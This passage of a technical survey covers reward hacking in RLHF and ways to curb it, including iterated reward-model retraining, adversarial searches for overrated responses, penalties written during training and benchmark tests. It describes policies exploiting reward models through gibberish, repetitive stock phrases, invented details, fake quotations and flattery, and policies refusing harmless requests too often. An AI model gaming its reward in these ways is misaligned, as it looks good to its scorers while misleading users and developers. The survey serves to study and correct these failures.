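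Chat models in production show a similar effect. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes reward models that developers retrained as each new batch of comparisons arrived. On batches they had not yet been trained on, later ones in the series, these models correctly predicted only about 55% to 60% of preferences in one type of chat data and 50% to 55% in another. Training on a new batch raised accuracy on that batch, in one case to 74% and 67%, without lowering accuracy on older ones. Users and topics may also have changed between batches, so changes in the policy may not explain the whole drop.

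### Fresh comparisons in each round

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the loop four times with a simulated annotator. In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs. The researchers then trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model and optimised a 410-million-parameter policy against it, with a very weak KL penalty.

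In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. When the researchers restarted the policy from its original state each round, the gold reward in the fourth round stayed positive even at high divergences. Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best, probably in part because it gave the last reward model four times as much data as the first. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons had no more data than the first and still did much better, so their improvement must have come from which responses were compared.

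The gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. Correcting the reward model did not repair a policy that had already learned to exploit it. When each round continued from the previous policy, the average gold reward never rose above zero in the last two rounds. Restarting from the original policy avoided this but lost the progress made in earlier rounds.

As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model's labels were correct by definition, which favours the loop.

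### Reusing stored comparisons

New labels are expensive, but some of a developer's existing comparisons may resemble the policy's current output. In *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, Krishna and Sahoo (2024) pause policy training, have the current policy answer the stored prompts, and measure how similar its answers are in style to the stored responses. They then retrain the reward model on the 2,000 closest of about 75,000 pairs and resume policy training.

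They used GPT-2 medium (345 million parameters) to test four ways of choosing the closest pairs. The table shows how often Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the resulting policy's answers to those of a policy trained in the ordinary way.

| Stored response that had to resemble the policy's answer | Against 2,000 random pairs, round 1 | Round 2 | Against 75,000 pairs, round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
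| Both responses | 54% | 55% | 38% | 41% |
| Preferred in half the pairs, rejected in the other half | 50% | 53% | 36% | 55% |
| Rejected response | 53% | 57% | 37% | 55% |
| Preferred response | 56% | 59% | 40% | 41% |

By the second round, every selection beat random pairs. The two that also beat the full dataset both deliberately included pairs whose rejected response resembled the policy's answers. This makes sense, because such pairs give the reward model examples of what is wrong with the policy's current behaviour. But matching on the preferred response did best against random pairs, and win rates jumped by 18 or 19 points in a single round, which suggests a lot of chance variation. Training time also differed, at about 1.5 hours per round against 56 hours with the full dataset, and a policy that trains for less time has less opportunity to exploit its reward model.

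Ackermann and colleagues keep all the stored pairs and change how much each one counts. The weight of a pair with responses A and B is

weight = [π_now(A) × π_now(B)] / [π_start(A) × π_start(B)]

If the current policy is twice as likely as the starting policy to write A and three times as likely to write B, the pair counts six times. They retrain the reward model with these weights after each stage of policy training. They also measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, because the new reward model should be accurate near the latest policy.

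Three stages of this method raised a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, and a 6.9-billion-parameter policy's from 64.9% to 79.8%. An 8-billion-parameter gold model was both annotator and judge. Gains on chatbot prompts were only about three points.

Most of the benefit may come from moving the KL reference rather than from the weights. In one set of runs, ordinary training reached 59.6% and the full method 71.7%, but moving the KL reference without changing the reward model reached 67.5%. The weights used for language models were also very mild. Likelihood ratios for whole responses can be extremely large or small, so the researchers raised each weight to the power 0.001. A pair that the current policy is a million times less likely to write still counts about 99% as much as before.

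Like the reweighting in the previous section, neither approach can supply a comparison that nobody has made.

### Searching for overrated responses

Developers can also train a separate policy just to find responses that the reward model overrates. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* introduces a method for this called Adv-RM. It uses two reward models, the target R₁ and a second model R₂, both scaled to the same average and spread. The searching policy receives

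reward = R₁ − λR₂, if R₁ is above the starting policy's average score for the prompt

reward = R₁ − C, otherwise

The researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ, so the policy gets the most reward by writing text that R₂ scores very low and R₁ scores above average. C is large enough that text missing the threshold always gets less reward. When the two models had equal weight, the search's success rate in a simulated test fell from 93% to 16%.

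Adv-RM builds new training pairs without human labelling. It keeps responses on which the two reward models disagree unusually strongly and pairs each one with a response from the starting policy, which it labels as preferred. The preferred response must score above average on R₁ but below the overrated one, so R₁ ranks every new pair wrongly. The researchers added about 1,000 such pairs, retrained the reward model from scratch and searched again. After two rounds, the search stopped finding exploits.

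These automatic labels rely on the assumption that disagreement between the models indicates poor quality. In a simulated test, disagreement had almost no correlation with gold reward on ordinary responses (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation on the responses the search had found (−0.70). The search does not find responses that both models overrate.

The search exposed crude faults in leading reward models. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt. Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter model rewarded long answers with gibberish in the middle, and its 340-billion-parameter model rewarded answers without punctuation. Human judges agreed that the higher-scoring response was worse in 79% to 100% of the pairs, depending on the reward model. The figure was 18% to 24% for policies that had trained too long against the same reward models.

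Policies trained with the retrained reward models kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained with ordinary ones, as judged mostly by other language models. Peak quality in the simulated setting rose only slightly, so retraining mainly delayed the decline in quality. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the policies worse, perhaps because the exploits were too similar. The procedure took three times as much computation as ordinary training.

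*Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, which searches one token at a time for bad responses that the reward model overrates and good responses that it underrates. To find the bad responses, REFORM uses a policy trained on reversed labels and, among the most probable next tokens, favours those that raise the reward model's score. To find the good ones, it uses a normally trained policy and favours tokens that lower the score. It runs these searches on the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, keeps the new responses that the reward model misorders, and retrains the model on the corrected pairs.

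REFORM made 7-billion-parameter reward models less sensitive on average to padding, repetition, misspelling and capital letters. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. Policies optimised against the new models produced answers that were slightly less harmful. These tests used only best-of-16 sampling, DPO and early-stopped PPO, so they do not show whether REFORM delays a decline under heavy optimisation.

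### How one exploit can hide another

Adding a second hack to Gans's example from an earlier section shows why a single round of retraining may not be enough. The original example had a good response with a proxy reward of 0.62 and a hack with 0.64. Suppose the second hack has a proxy reward of 0.63, a true acceptability of 0.4 and a starting probability of 1%. Under heavy optimisation (λ = 0.002), the first hack makes up 99.6% of responses and the second only 0.3%, so a reviewer who reads 100 responses will probably see only the first hack.

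Suppose retraining lowers the first hack's score to 0.50. The first hack disappears, and the second rises to 75% of responses. Average acceptability improves from 0.40 to 0.52 but stays well below its starting level of 0.74. The second hack existed before retraining, and a second round would expose it. The number of rounds needed depends on how many bad responses score above the good ones.

Wolf and colleagues describe the ideal end point as a reward model that would stay the same if developers optimised against it and then retrained it. By a known theorem, repeated retraining reaches such a point under certain conditions, including that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the responses. Policy optimisation can break this condition, as in the example, so the loop is not guaranteed to settle.

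### Counselling and fiction under a reward model alone

Baldo and colleagues tested retraining with a much larger policy, a 35-billion-parameter model that they trained for 200 steps on each of two tasks. One was the counselling task from the first section, scored by a proprietary reward model. The other was writing short stories, scored by a public reward model trained on human preferences.

To estimate true quality, they used two benchmarks with language models as judges. MindEval rates simulated counselling sessions from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing rates stories from 0 to 100. On both tasks the reward model's score kept rising, while the benchmark score rose and then fell.

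The policy's responses became repetitive. Sixty percent of counselling replies opened with "Okay", and almost all stories came to contain "galactic", whatever the prompt. The repetition also spread to the model's written reasoning, which the reward model did not score. The share of reasoning texts that named the Reddit forum the story prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%.

About half of the decline on MindEval came from one of its five criteria, which measures whether replies sound natural and avoid formulas. That score fell from 3.29 at the policy's peak to 2.52 late in training, while clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54.

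The MindEval score still rose and then fell when the reward model could see more of the conversation. In this experiment, the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model could see its earlier replies.

### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues' solution, Dynalize, leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts penalties from its score:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

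Every five steps, Dynalize has a large language model read 32 recent responses, along with their scores and the current penalties. The model looks for bad habits among responses that scored above the average for their prompt, and can add one penalty if a habit appears in responses to at least two prompts. A smaller model then checks every new response against the list of penalties. Dynalize drops a penalty once no sampled response triggers it.

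Suppose a reply that opens with "Okay" scores 1.2 and a plainer reply scores 0.9. Training favours the first reply unless a penalty applies. One penalty lowers the first reply's reward to 0.7, so training favours the plainer reply instead. In the counselling run, replies opening with "Okay" at first became more common, just as they had without penalties, until a penalty applied to them.

The table shows the benchmark scores with and without penalties.

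| | Counselling, best | Counselling, step 200 | Fiction, best | Fiction, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Penalties raised the peak and greatly reduced the later decline. The same language model wrote the penalties and judged the benchmarks, which could have favoured Dynalize, but two other language models also rated Dynalize clearly higher on the same counselling sessions. No clinicians rated the replies.

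Dynalize can act only after a habit has appeared, but it should act soon after. The training method compares responses to the same prompt, so a penalty cancels out if all of them trigger it. For example, a penalty for "galactic" would have little effect once nearly every story contained the word.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) also adjust the reward during training but detect exploits differently. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, they first train one model to exploit a frozen reward model and another to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. They then reduce the reward for responses that the second model identifies as likely exploits. A detector trained on one kind of task also helped to suppress exploits on others, which a written penalty for a particular phrase is unlikely to do.

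### Retraining on the discovered exploits

The penalties also gave Baldo and colleagues a list of exploits and many examples of each, which they used to test data curation directly. In each new counselling pair, the preferred response triggered no penalty and scored above the 75th percentile on the old reward model, while the rejected response to the same prompt triggered at least one penalty. The researchers added about 15,000 such pairs to the original 30,000 or so and trained a new reward model.

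Retraining hardly changed test accuracy, which went from 78.48% to 78.61%. When a policy was trained against the new reward model, its MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept climbing. Penalties improved the results with this reward model too.

Baldo and colleagues report that the exploits they found with the new model were mostly different from the original ones. Some were clearly new, such as ending a conversation with a single word like "Night." Many of the original exploits had made replies longer, so the added pairs may have taught the reward model to favour brevity too much. But at least six of the 15 new penalties closely match earlier ones. Both lists include asking several questions at once, repeating the patient's words before a question, and explaining the clinical reasons for a suggestion at length. Retraining therefore seems to have left some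 known exploits in place and allowed new ones.

### Why the results differ

The positive and negative results conflict less than they seem to, because retraining can make a reward model considerably more useful without making it safe to optimise against indefinitely. Baldo and colleagues asked whether quality still declined eventually, and it did. Wolf and colleagues also found some overoptimisation after four rounds, and Adv-RM mainly delayed the decline.

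The choice of pairs may explain much of the remaining difference. Adv-RM adds only pairs that the old reward model orders wrongly, and training on these changes its scores the most. Baldo and colleagues did not require the old model to be wrong, and their preferred responses already scored in the top quarter. If the rejected responses had the same spread of scores as responses overall, the old model would have ordered about 88% of the new pairs correctly. The rejected responses were exploits, which probably scored above average, so the true figure may be lower.

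Choosing preferred responses by the old model's score could also have reinforced undiscovered exploits. In the example with two hacks, when the list covers only the first, the second receives no penalty and scores higher than the good response. The rule would favour the second hack as a preferred response, and retraining would then teach the reward model to score it even higher. Adv-RM also uses the old model's score to choose preferred responses, but takes them from the starting policy, which has not been optimised to exploit that model.

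Better labels might have avoided this. No psychologist judged the 15,000 new pairs, so the experiment shows the limits of automatic relabelling more clearly than those of expert correction. Developers have a more reliable source of labels when a program can check answers. *Cooper* (2025) reports less reward hacking from updating the reward model during policy training with rules that identify correct answers very precisely, but counselling has no such rules.

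Baldo and colleagues also retrained only once, on one task, while Wolf and colleagues needed about three rounds to get most of the benefit. Because the counselling data and reward model are private, other researchers cannot repeat the test with better pairs or more rounds.

Ordinary preference pairs may be unable to correct some of these exploits. An annotator who sees a single reply that opens with "Okay" has no reason to reject it. The problem is how often the policy uses this opening, which a reward model that scores one response at a time cannot measure. Labelling every such reply as worse would make the reward model penalise a good way to begin. Dynalize can detect the repetition because the model that writes its penalties reads many responses together.

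## Testing whether curation removed the problem

Much of the evidence for curation is a reward model's accuracy on prepared comparisons, which can understate or overstate the benefit. Lin and colleagues' filter produced better policies even though accuracy hardly changed. Retraining made Baldo and colleagues' model slightly more accurate, but the policy trained against it learned new exploits. Developers who have curated a dataset therefore need to know what the standard tests can detect and what else to measure.

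### What the benchmarks measure

RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, has 2,985 prompts according to *RM-R1* (2025), covering ordinary chat, harder chat, reasoning and safety. Each prompt comes with a better and a worse response, and the reward model is correct if it scores the better one higher, so random guessing would be correct about 50% of the time.

*RM-Bench* (2024) introduced the style test described earlier, in which the better and worse responses differ only subtly in content. The average score can hide how far a reward model relies on style. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that the top-ranked model in the original tests averaged 70.1%, but scored 89.0% when style favoured the better response and 46.6%, worse than guessing, when style favoured the worse one.

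*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the reward model one good response and three bad ones for most prompts, so guessing scores 25%. A model that wins 90% of pairwise comparisons would beat all three bad responses only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. This may partly explain why models score about 20 points lower than on RewardBench. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are real user requests that had not appeared in public datasets, so a reward model is less likely to have seen them in training. The prompts test factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and obeying precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

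A sixth category, Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Suppose a reward model scores "red" 3.0, "green" 2.8 and the wrong answer "brown" 1.0. The gap between the correct answers is 0.2, and the gap between "green" and "brown" is 1.8, so the model does well. If "green" scored 1.2 instead, the model would still rank both correct answers above "brown", but training would favour "red" over "green" much more strongly than "green" over "brown". The Ties score penalises this, so it is one of the few benchmark measures that depend on the size of score differences as well as their order.

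### Whether scores predict the trained policy

A reward model's score on one benchmark only loosely predicts its scores on others. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compared 31 open reward models and found that gains on RewardBench from about 80% to over 90% did not reliably come with gains on newer benchmarks. In its results, one 0.6-billion-parameter model scored ten points below a 27-billion-parameter model on RewardBench but averaged 1.6 points above it on the other six benchmarks.

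Whether a high score leads to a good policy matters more. Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Ivison and colleagues trained the same 13-billion-parameter policy with PPO against four reward models. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score, 79.8%, produced the policy with the lowest average on later tests, and one that scored 73.6% produced the best policy. This is weak evidence that RewardBench ranked the models in the wrong order, because the policies' averages differed by only 1.2 points, each policy came from a single run, and the larger reward models used a weaker KL penalty. But it does show that a six-point lead on RewardBench did not guarantee a better policy.

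In a more systematic 2025 study, Xueru Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with increasing amounts of label noise. They optimised a policy against each one and used the other reward models as gold standards. RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-n sampling results and 0.61 with PPO results, where 1 means identical rankings. Reward models with similar accuracy still produced quite different policies. The ten models also varied widely in quality because of the different noise levels, so accuracy probably predicts less among leading models that all score above 90%.

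Other comparisons point the same way:

- *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a better Arena-Hard score after training, and that a reward model's vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more. Policies trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised their scores by writing longer answers, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept lengths much more stable.
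- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. Two earlier benchmarks of this kind had rank correlations of only 0.03 and 0.14 with PPO results, and the new one reached 0.37.
- *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before choosing. Accuracy on three benchmarks predicted the trained policies' performance poorly. A score that also takes account of the reasons did much better, with a correlation of 0.947 on one benchmark, but it cannot be applied to reward models that output only a number.

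Papers introducing newer benchmarks report more encouraging results. *RM-Bench* reports a strong correlation with policy performance, though Lamparth and colleagues note that its PPO check covered only four reward models. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly with best-of-n sampling results. For PPO, however, results could get much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different model families, even if the reward model scored well. A single leaderboard therefore cannot show that the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another.

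Benchmarks are still useful for rejecting bad reward models. A model that scores 46.6% when style and content conflict has an obvious flaw, and researchers can find it without training a policy. The evidence gives much less reason to trust a high score.

### How fixing one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth and colleagues studied one way a correction can pass its tests and still fail. In what they call reward bias substitution, a developer makes the reward model rely less on one spurious feature, and optimisation then exploits another.

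Removing the reward for one spurious feature can lead the policy to exploit another more, because spurious features often occur together. Language models sometimes write longer answers when they are uncertain because they add qualifications, so a reward for length indirectly encourages qualifications. If the developer removes that reward, and the reward model also rewards sounding confident, the policy can get a higher reward by dropping the qualifications. The reward for confidence hasn't changed, but the reward for length no longer offsets it.

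Connections between features can be hard to predict. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for differences between models and posts. This suggests penalising length could also favour flattery. But when the researchers separately asked the models for a simple verdict on who was at fault, the verdicts had no reliable connection with length.

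To classify a correction, the researchers compare a policy optimised against the original reward model with one optimised against the corrected version. They check how true quality changed and whether any spurious feature other than the targeted one became more or less common.

| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
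| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

In a contaminated success, the correction introduces a new problem but does more good than harm. This is easy to mistake for a clean success, and the new problem may grow under heavier optimisation. Overcorrection can mean that the correction was too strong, or that it removed something useful, such as length, which sometimes reflects real detail.

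Under these classes, any change in another spurious feature, in either direction, counts as a side effect. A correction for length that also reduced flattery would be classed as contaminated. A developer should therefore look at the direction of each change as well as the class.

The researchers also warn that a correction's success can depend on the data used to design it. A length correction fitted to human judgements might succeed where one fitted to a language model's judgements fails, because the two kinds of judge reward length differently.

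### Why a benchmark cannot tell the outcomes apart

The responses used to evaluate a reward model form the test distribution, and the responses an optimised policy writes form the policy distribution. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed only on the test distribution can always distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the benchmark's creators know the exact quality of every test response.

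The proof uses an example with three features, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. The original reward is the sum of all three. The correction removes length, so the new reward is confidence plus quality. Each feature follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose a developer uses both rewards with four starting policies. Confidence and quality are unrelated in all four, but length is related to them differently in each. With a KL penalty of β = 1, the original reward raises average quality by 1 + ρ, where ρ is the correlation between length and quality in the starting policy. The corrected reward raises it by 1, so the correction changes average quality by −ρ. The same calculation applies to confidence.

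| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

(The original proof uses a positive correlation between length and confidence, so confidence falls. The negative one here matches the case where longer answers contain more qualifications.)

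Every row uses the same two reward models and test responses, so the benchmark scores do not change between rows. The outcomes differ because of the starting policy, which the benchmark does not measure. Malik and colleagues' finding about mismatched model families fits this pattern, although they did not test this explanation.

The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. It also depends on the test responses coming from somewhere other than the starting policy. If they come from that policy, a developer can estimate what the optimised policy would write by weighting each response by exp(score/β). The estimate becomes unreliable under heavy optimisation, when the optimised policy mostly writes responses that the starting policy rarely produces and that the sample may not include.

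Accuracy also doesn't reflect the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged but has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β. This matters for curation because cleaner labels can increase the scale. In the earlier example, removing the random label errors widened the fitted score gap from 0.85 to 2.2. Using the new reward model with the same β is then like cutting the KL penalty by about 60%. A policy trained with the cleaner data could look worse only because the developer had unknowingly optimised it harder.

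### What measurements on the policy add

Lamparth and colleagues also proved that a developer can identify the outcome from measurements on the two optimised policies alone. The developer needs to measure the change in average true quality and the change in the average of each spurious feature.

The proof is short because these quantities define the classes, but they are hard to obtain in practice. True quality usually has to come from human experts or from tests with known answers. Someone also has to list the spurious features, and the result covers only that list. A developer who tracks length, confidence and sycophancy can conclude that the correction did not shift the policy towards any of these three, but the correction may have shifted the policy towards another feature, such as a new stock phrase.

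Averages can also miss a change. If half of a policy's answers become much longer and half become much shorter, average length can stay the same.

Public evaluations of policies, such as AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, estimate quality from a policy's own responses, but they don't report how other spurious features changed.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To look for substitution in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with Group Relative Policy Optimization. The reward model was the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, and they subtracted a penalty for length:

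reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

With λ = 8, every additional 100 tokens lowered the score by eight points. Policies were trained for 600 steps with each of three values of λ, using four random seeds for each value. They were then tested on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and on trivia questions from TriviaQA, where the policy also had to state how likely its answer was to be right.

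| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The penalty cut the average response from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But TriviaQA accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.41 while stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. MMLU accuracy did not fall, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the correction a success. The penalty did not significantly change sycophancy, measured by how often the policy gave up a correct answer when challenged.

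The researchers classify this as harmful substitution. The harm is clear, but the evidence for substitution is weaker. The gap between confidence and accuracy widened by 0.19, of which 0.15 came from lower accuracy and only 0.04 from higher confidence. The penalty may have reduced factual accuracy directly and raised confidence only as a minor side effect, which would be closer to overcorrection. Other studies have found that reward models score confident wording higher, but Lamparth and colleagues did not check whether this reward model did so on these responses. They also used only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

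The results varied a lot between seeds. The 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52. Sampling 1,000 questions explains only about 0.03 either way, so most of this range must come from differences between training runs. A single run could easily have shown a much smaller or larger effect.

Lamparth and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Miao and colleagues, who tested a similar length penalty on three other models. The policies' win rates still fell late in training, and the remaining problem was excessive refusal. The study gave examples of the refusals but did not compare how often policies refused with and without the penalty.

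### Two published corrections under best-of-n sampling

The researchers then re-examined two published methods for removing length bias from a trained reward model. One, by Zeyu Huang and colleagues, estimates how scores rise with length across a dataset and subtracts the trend. The other, by Fein and colleagues, finds a direction in the reward model's internal activity that separates long responses from short ones, and removes it. Three of the researchers also helped develop the second method.

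Subtracting an overall trend from reward scores can create a new bias. Suppose one prompt has responses of 100 and 200 words, which both score 1, and another has responses of 300 and 400 words, which both score 3. Across all four responses, scores rise by 0.8 for every 100 words, because the second prompt has longer and higher-scoring responses. Subtracting this trend removes the overall correlation, but the shorter response to each prompt now scores 0.8 points higher than the longer one. Best-of-n sampling compares only responses to the same prompt, so the subtraction has biased a reward model that was neutral on length towards short responses.

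The re-evaluation produced a similar result. Lamparth and colleagues generated 64 responses to each prompt and had five reward models choose the best, with and without each correction. On AlpacaEval prompts, subtracting the trend cut the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 overall, but within prompts it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The table shows the within-prompt correlations and how often a judge preferred the corrected model's choices to the original model's.

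| Reward model | Correlation with length: original | Trend subtracted | Direction removed | Win rate: trend subtracted | Win rate: direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (older) | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen Institute, 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
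| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Subtracting the trend made all three Skywork models favour shorter responses. It significantly lowered the win rate for two of the five reward models and raised it for two others. It also reduced the Allen Institute model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 71.5% to 67.9%. Removing the internal direction brought the correlation closer to zero for every model and improved four win rates but lowered the fifth to 46.2%.

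Most of these effects are small, and the comparison may favour the second method. The researchers used a single standard setting for the trend subtraction, although its strength is adjustable. They also measured only one spurious feature, length, so they cannot say whether substitution or overcorrection caused the declines. The re-evaluation does show that a near-zero overall correlation is poor evidence that a length correction has worked.

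This mistake is less likely with preference datasets, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A developer who checks how often the longer response wins is already comparing lengths within each prompt.

### How far the findings apply to curated data

Both the length-penalty experiment and the re-evaluation changed the reward directly, without changing the training data. Curation changes the comparisons used to train a new reward model, which may differ from the old one in many ways at once.

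The proof about benchmarks also applies to a fixed curated dataset, because it requires only a reward model from before the change and one from after, whether the second came from subtracting a term or from retraining. It applies less directly to methods that collect new comparisons from the policy during training, because each starting policy would then lead to a different reward model. Measuring the two optimised policies works in both cases.

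There is little direct evidence on whether substitution happens after curation. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning, and none provided the evidence needed to confirm that a correction had improved quality without substitution. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of them the drop appeared only on re-evaluation. Another twelve reported that their policies improved, but did not measure enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on a policy's quality.

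Several of these works changed the data. Singhal and colleagues balanced it by length, and Bu and colleagues repeated this in 2025. Kim and colleagues (2026) added rewritten response pairs. The survey also includes RRM, Crome and the reweighting method from *Patterning in Practice*.

| Change to the data | Effect on the policy | Other features measured in its responses |
|---|---|---|
| Length balancing (Singhal and colleagues, RLCD data) | Preferred to the ordinary policy 44% of the time | None |
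| Length balancing (Bu and colleagues) | Won 25% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 45% | None |
| Responses from other prompts (RRM) | Length-corrected win rate rose by 19 points | None besides length |
| Rewritten pairs (Kim and colleagues) | Length-corrected win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2% | None |
| Better and worse rewrites, with ties (Crome) | Length-corrected win rate rose from 52.4% to 59.9% | Length and refusals |
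| Reweighted pairs (*Patterning in Practice*) | No policy trained | None |

The added pairs did better than length balancing, which fits the earlier argument that deleting pairs can create a new bias. In Bu and colleagues' test, the policy trained with balancing wrote answers averaging 125 tokens, down from 198 before training, which looks like overcorrection. Harmful substitution can't be ruled out without measurements of other features.

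Crome reports the most informative measurements. With best-of-n sampling, the refusal rate on harmless requests was 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points higher with its reward model than with the ordinary one, for every n tested. The difference is small and reported without an estimate of uncertainty, but a win rate would not show this kind of side effect.

The clearest sign of a side effect from changing the data is that the reweighting experiment reduced accuracy on safety questions that a model should answer. Where style favoured the helpful response, accuracy fell by 44 points. The drop came from giving less weight to training pairs in which a long, helpful answer was preferred to a short refusal. The reward model became less sensitive to style but more likely to favour unnecessary refusals. A benchmark revealed this because it scored these questions separately. Benchmarks can therefore expose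 some side effects of curation, although a good score cannot rule them out.

The length-penalty experiment is also mildly encouraging about curated data. Its reward model was trained on 26 million curated pairs, and training against it without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy almost unchanged. But the researchers did not repeat the training with an uncurated reward model, so we can't tell whether curation was the reason. The runs were also fairly short, and heavier optimisation might have changed the result.

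The same reward model still had exploitable preferences. Lamparth and colleagues describe a separate audit in which Zifan Wang and colleagues tested 17 suspected biases by rewriting responses without changing their length. The reward model gave higher scores for ten features that a strong language-model judge rated negatively, including triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. The auditors caution that a policy may not learn to exploit all of these preferences.

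To test curation directly, researchers would train two reward models that differ only in their training data, optimise the same policies against each model separately, and track a range of output features as well as quality.

### A test protocol for a curated dataset

The following procedure combines Lamparth and colleagues' recommendations with the lessons of the experiments above.

1. **Choose the measurements in advance.** List the spurious features to track in the policy's responses. Lamparth and colleagues recommend at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and formatting and refusals are sensible additions. For quality, use known answers or expert judgements where possible, and avoid any judge that helped to label the data.
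2. **Train a fair comparison.** Train one reward model on the original data and one on the curated data, with the same base model and settings. If curation removed pairs, train a third on a random subset of the same size. Otherwise an effect of dataset size could look like an effect of curation.
3. **Use benchmarks to find faults.** Look at each category separately, especially cases where style favours the worse response. Measure the correlation between score and length within prompts. Reject a reward model that fails, but don't approve one because it passes.
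4. **Compare the scales.** Record the standard deviation of both models' scores on the same responses. If they differ, rescale the scores or try several KL penalties, so that one policy does not receive much stronger optimisation than the other.
5. **Optimise more than one policy.** Use at least two starting policies from different model families. Best-of-n sampling is a cheap first test, but if the final product will use reinforcement learning, test that too. Continue beyond the planned amount of optimisation to see whether quality starts to fall, and repeat each run with several seeds.
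6. **Measure the optimised responses.** Compare quality and every listed feature between the policies trained on the original and curated data, with confidence intervals that include variation between seeds. With ten independent features and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, there is a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, so repeat the test before acting on a single small change.
7. **If quality fell, try a weaker version.** Apply only a quarter or half of the change, for example by adding fewer of the new pairs. If this beats the original data, the full change was too strong. If no amount helps, the curation may have removed something useful or shifted the policy towards another spurious feature.
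8. **Read the responses together.** Look through a large sample for habits that nobody listed, such as a repeated opening or an unusual word. Add any new habit to the list and measure it in the earlier policies as well, to find out whether curation introduced it.

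## Choosing training prompts and combining curation with other safeguards

The methods in earlier sections change the comparisons used to train the reward model. Developers can also choose which prompts the policy trains on. This leaves the reward model's errors in place but gives the policy fewer chances to learn to exploit them.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried this at ByteDance on policies with about 25 billion and 150 billion parameters. They first expanded their original one million prompts with five million new ones, mostly for mathematics, coding, instruction following and creative writing. The larger set did not improve results, and test scores peaked at about step 3,500 before falling.

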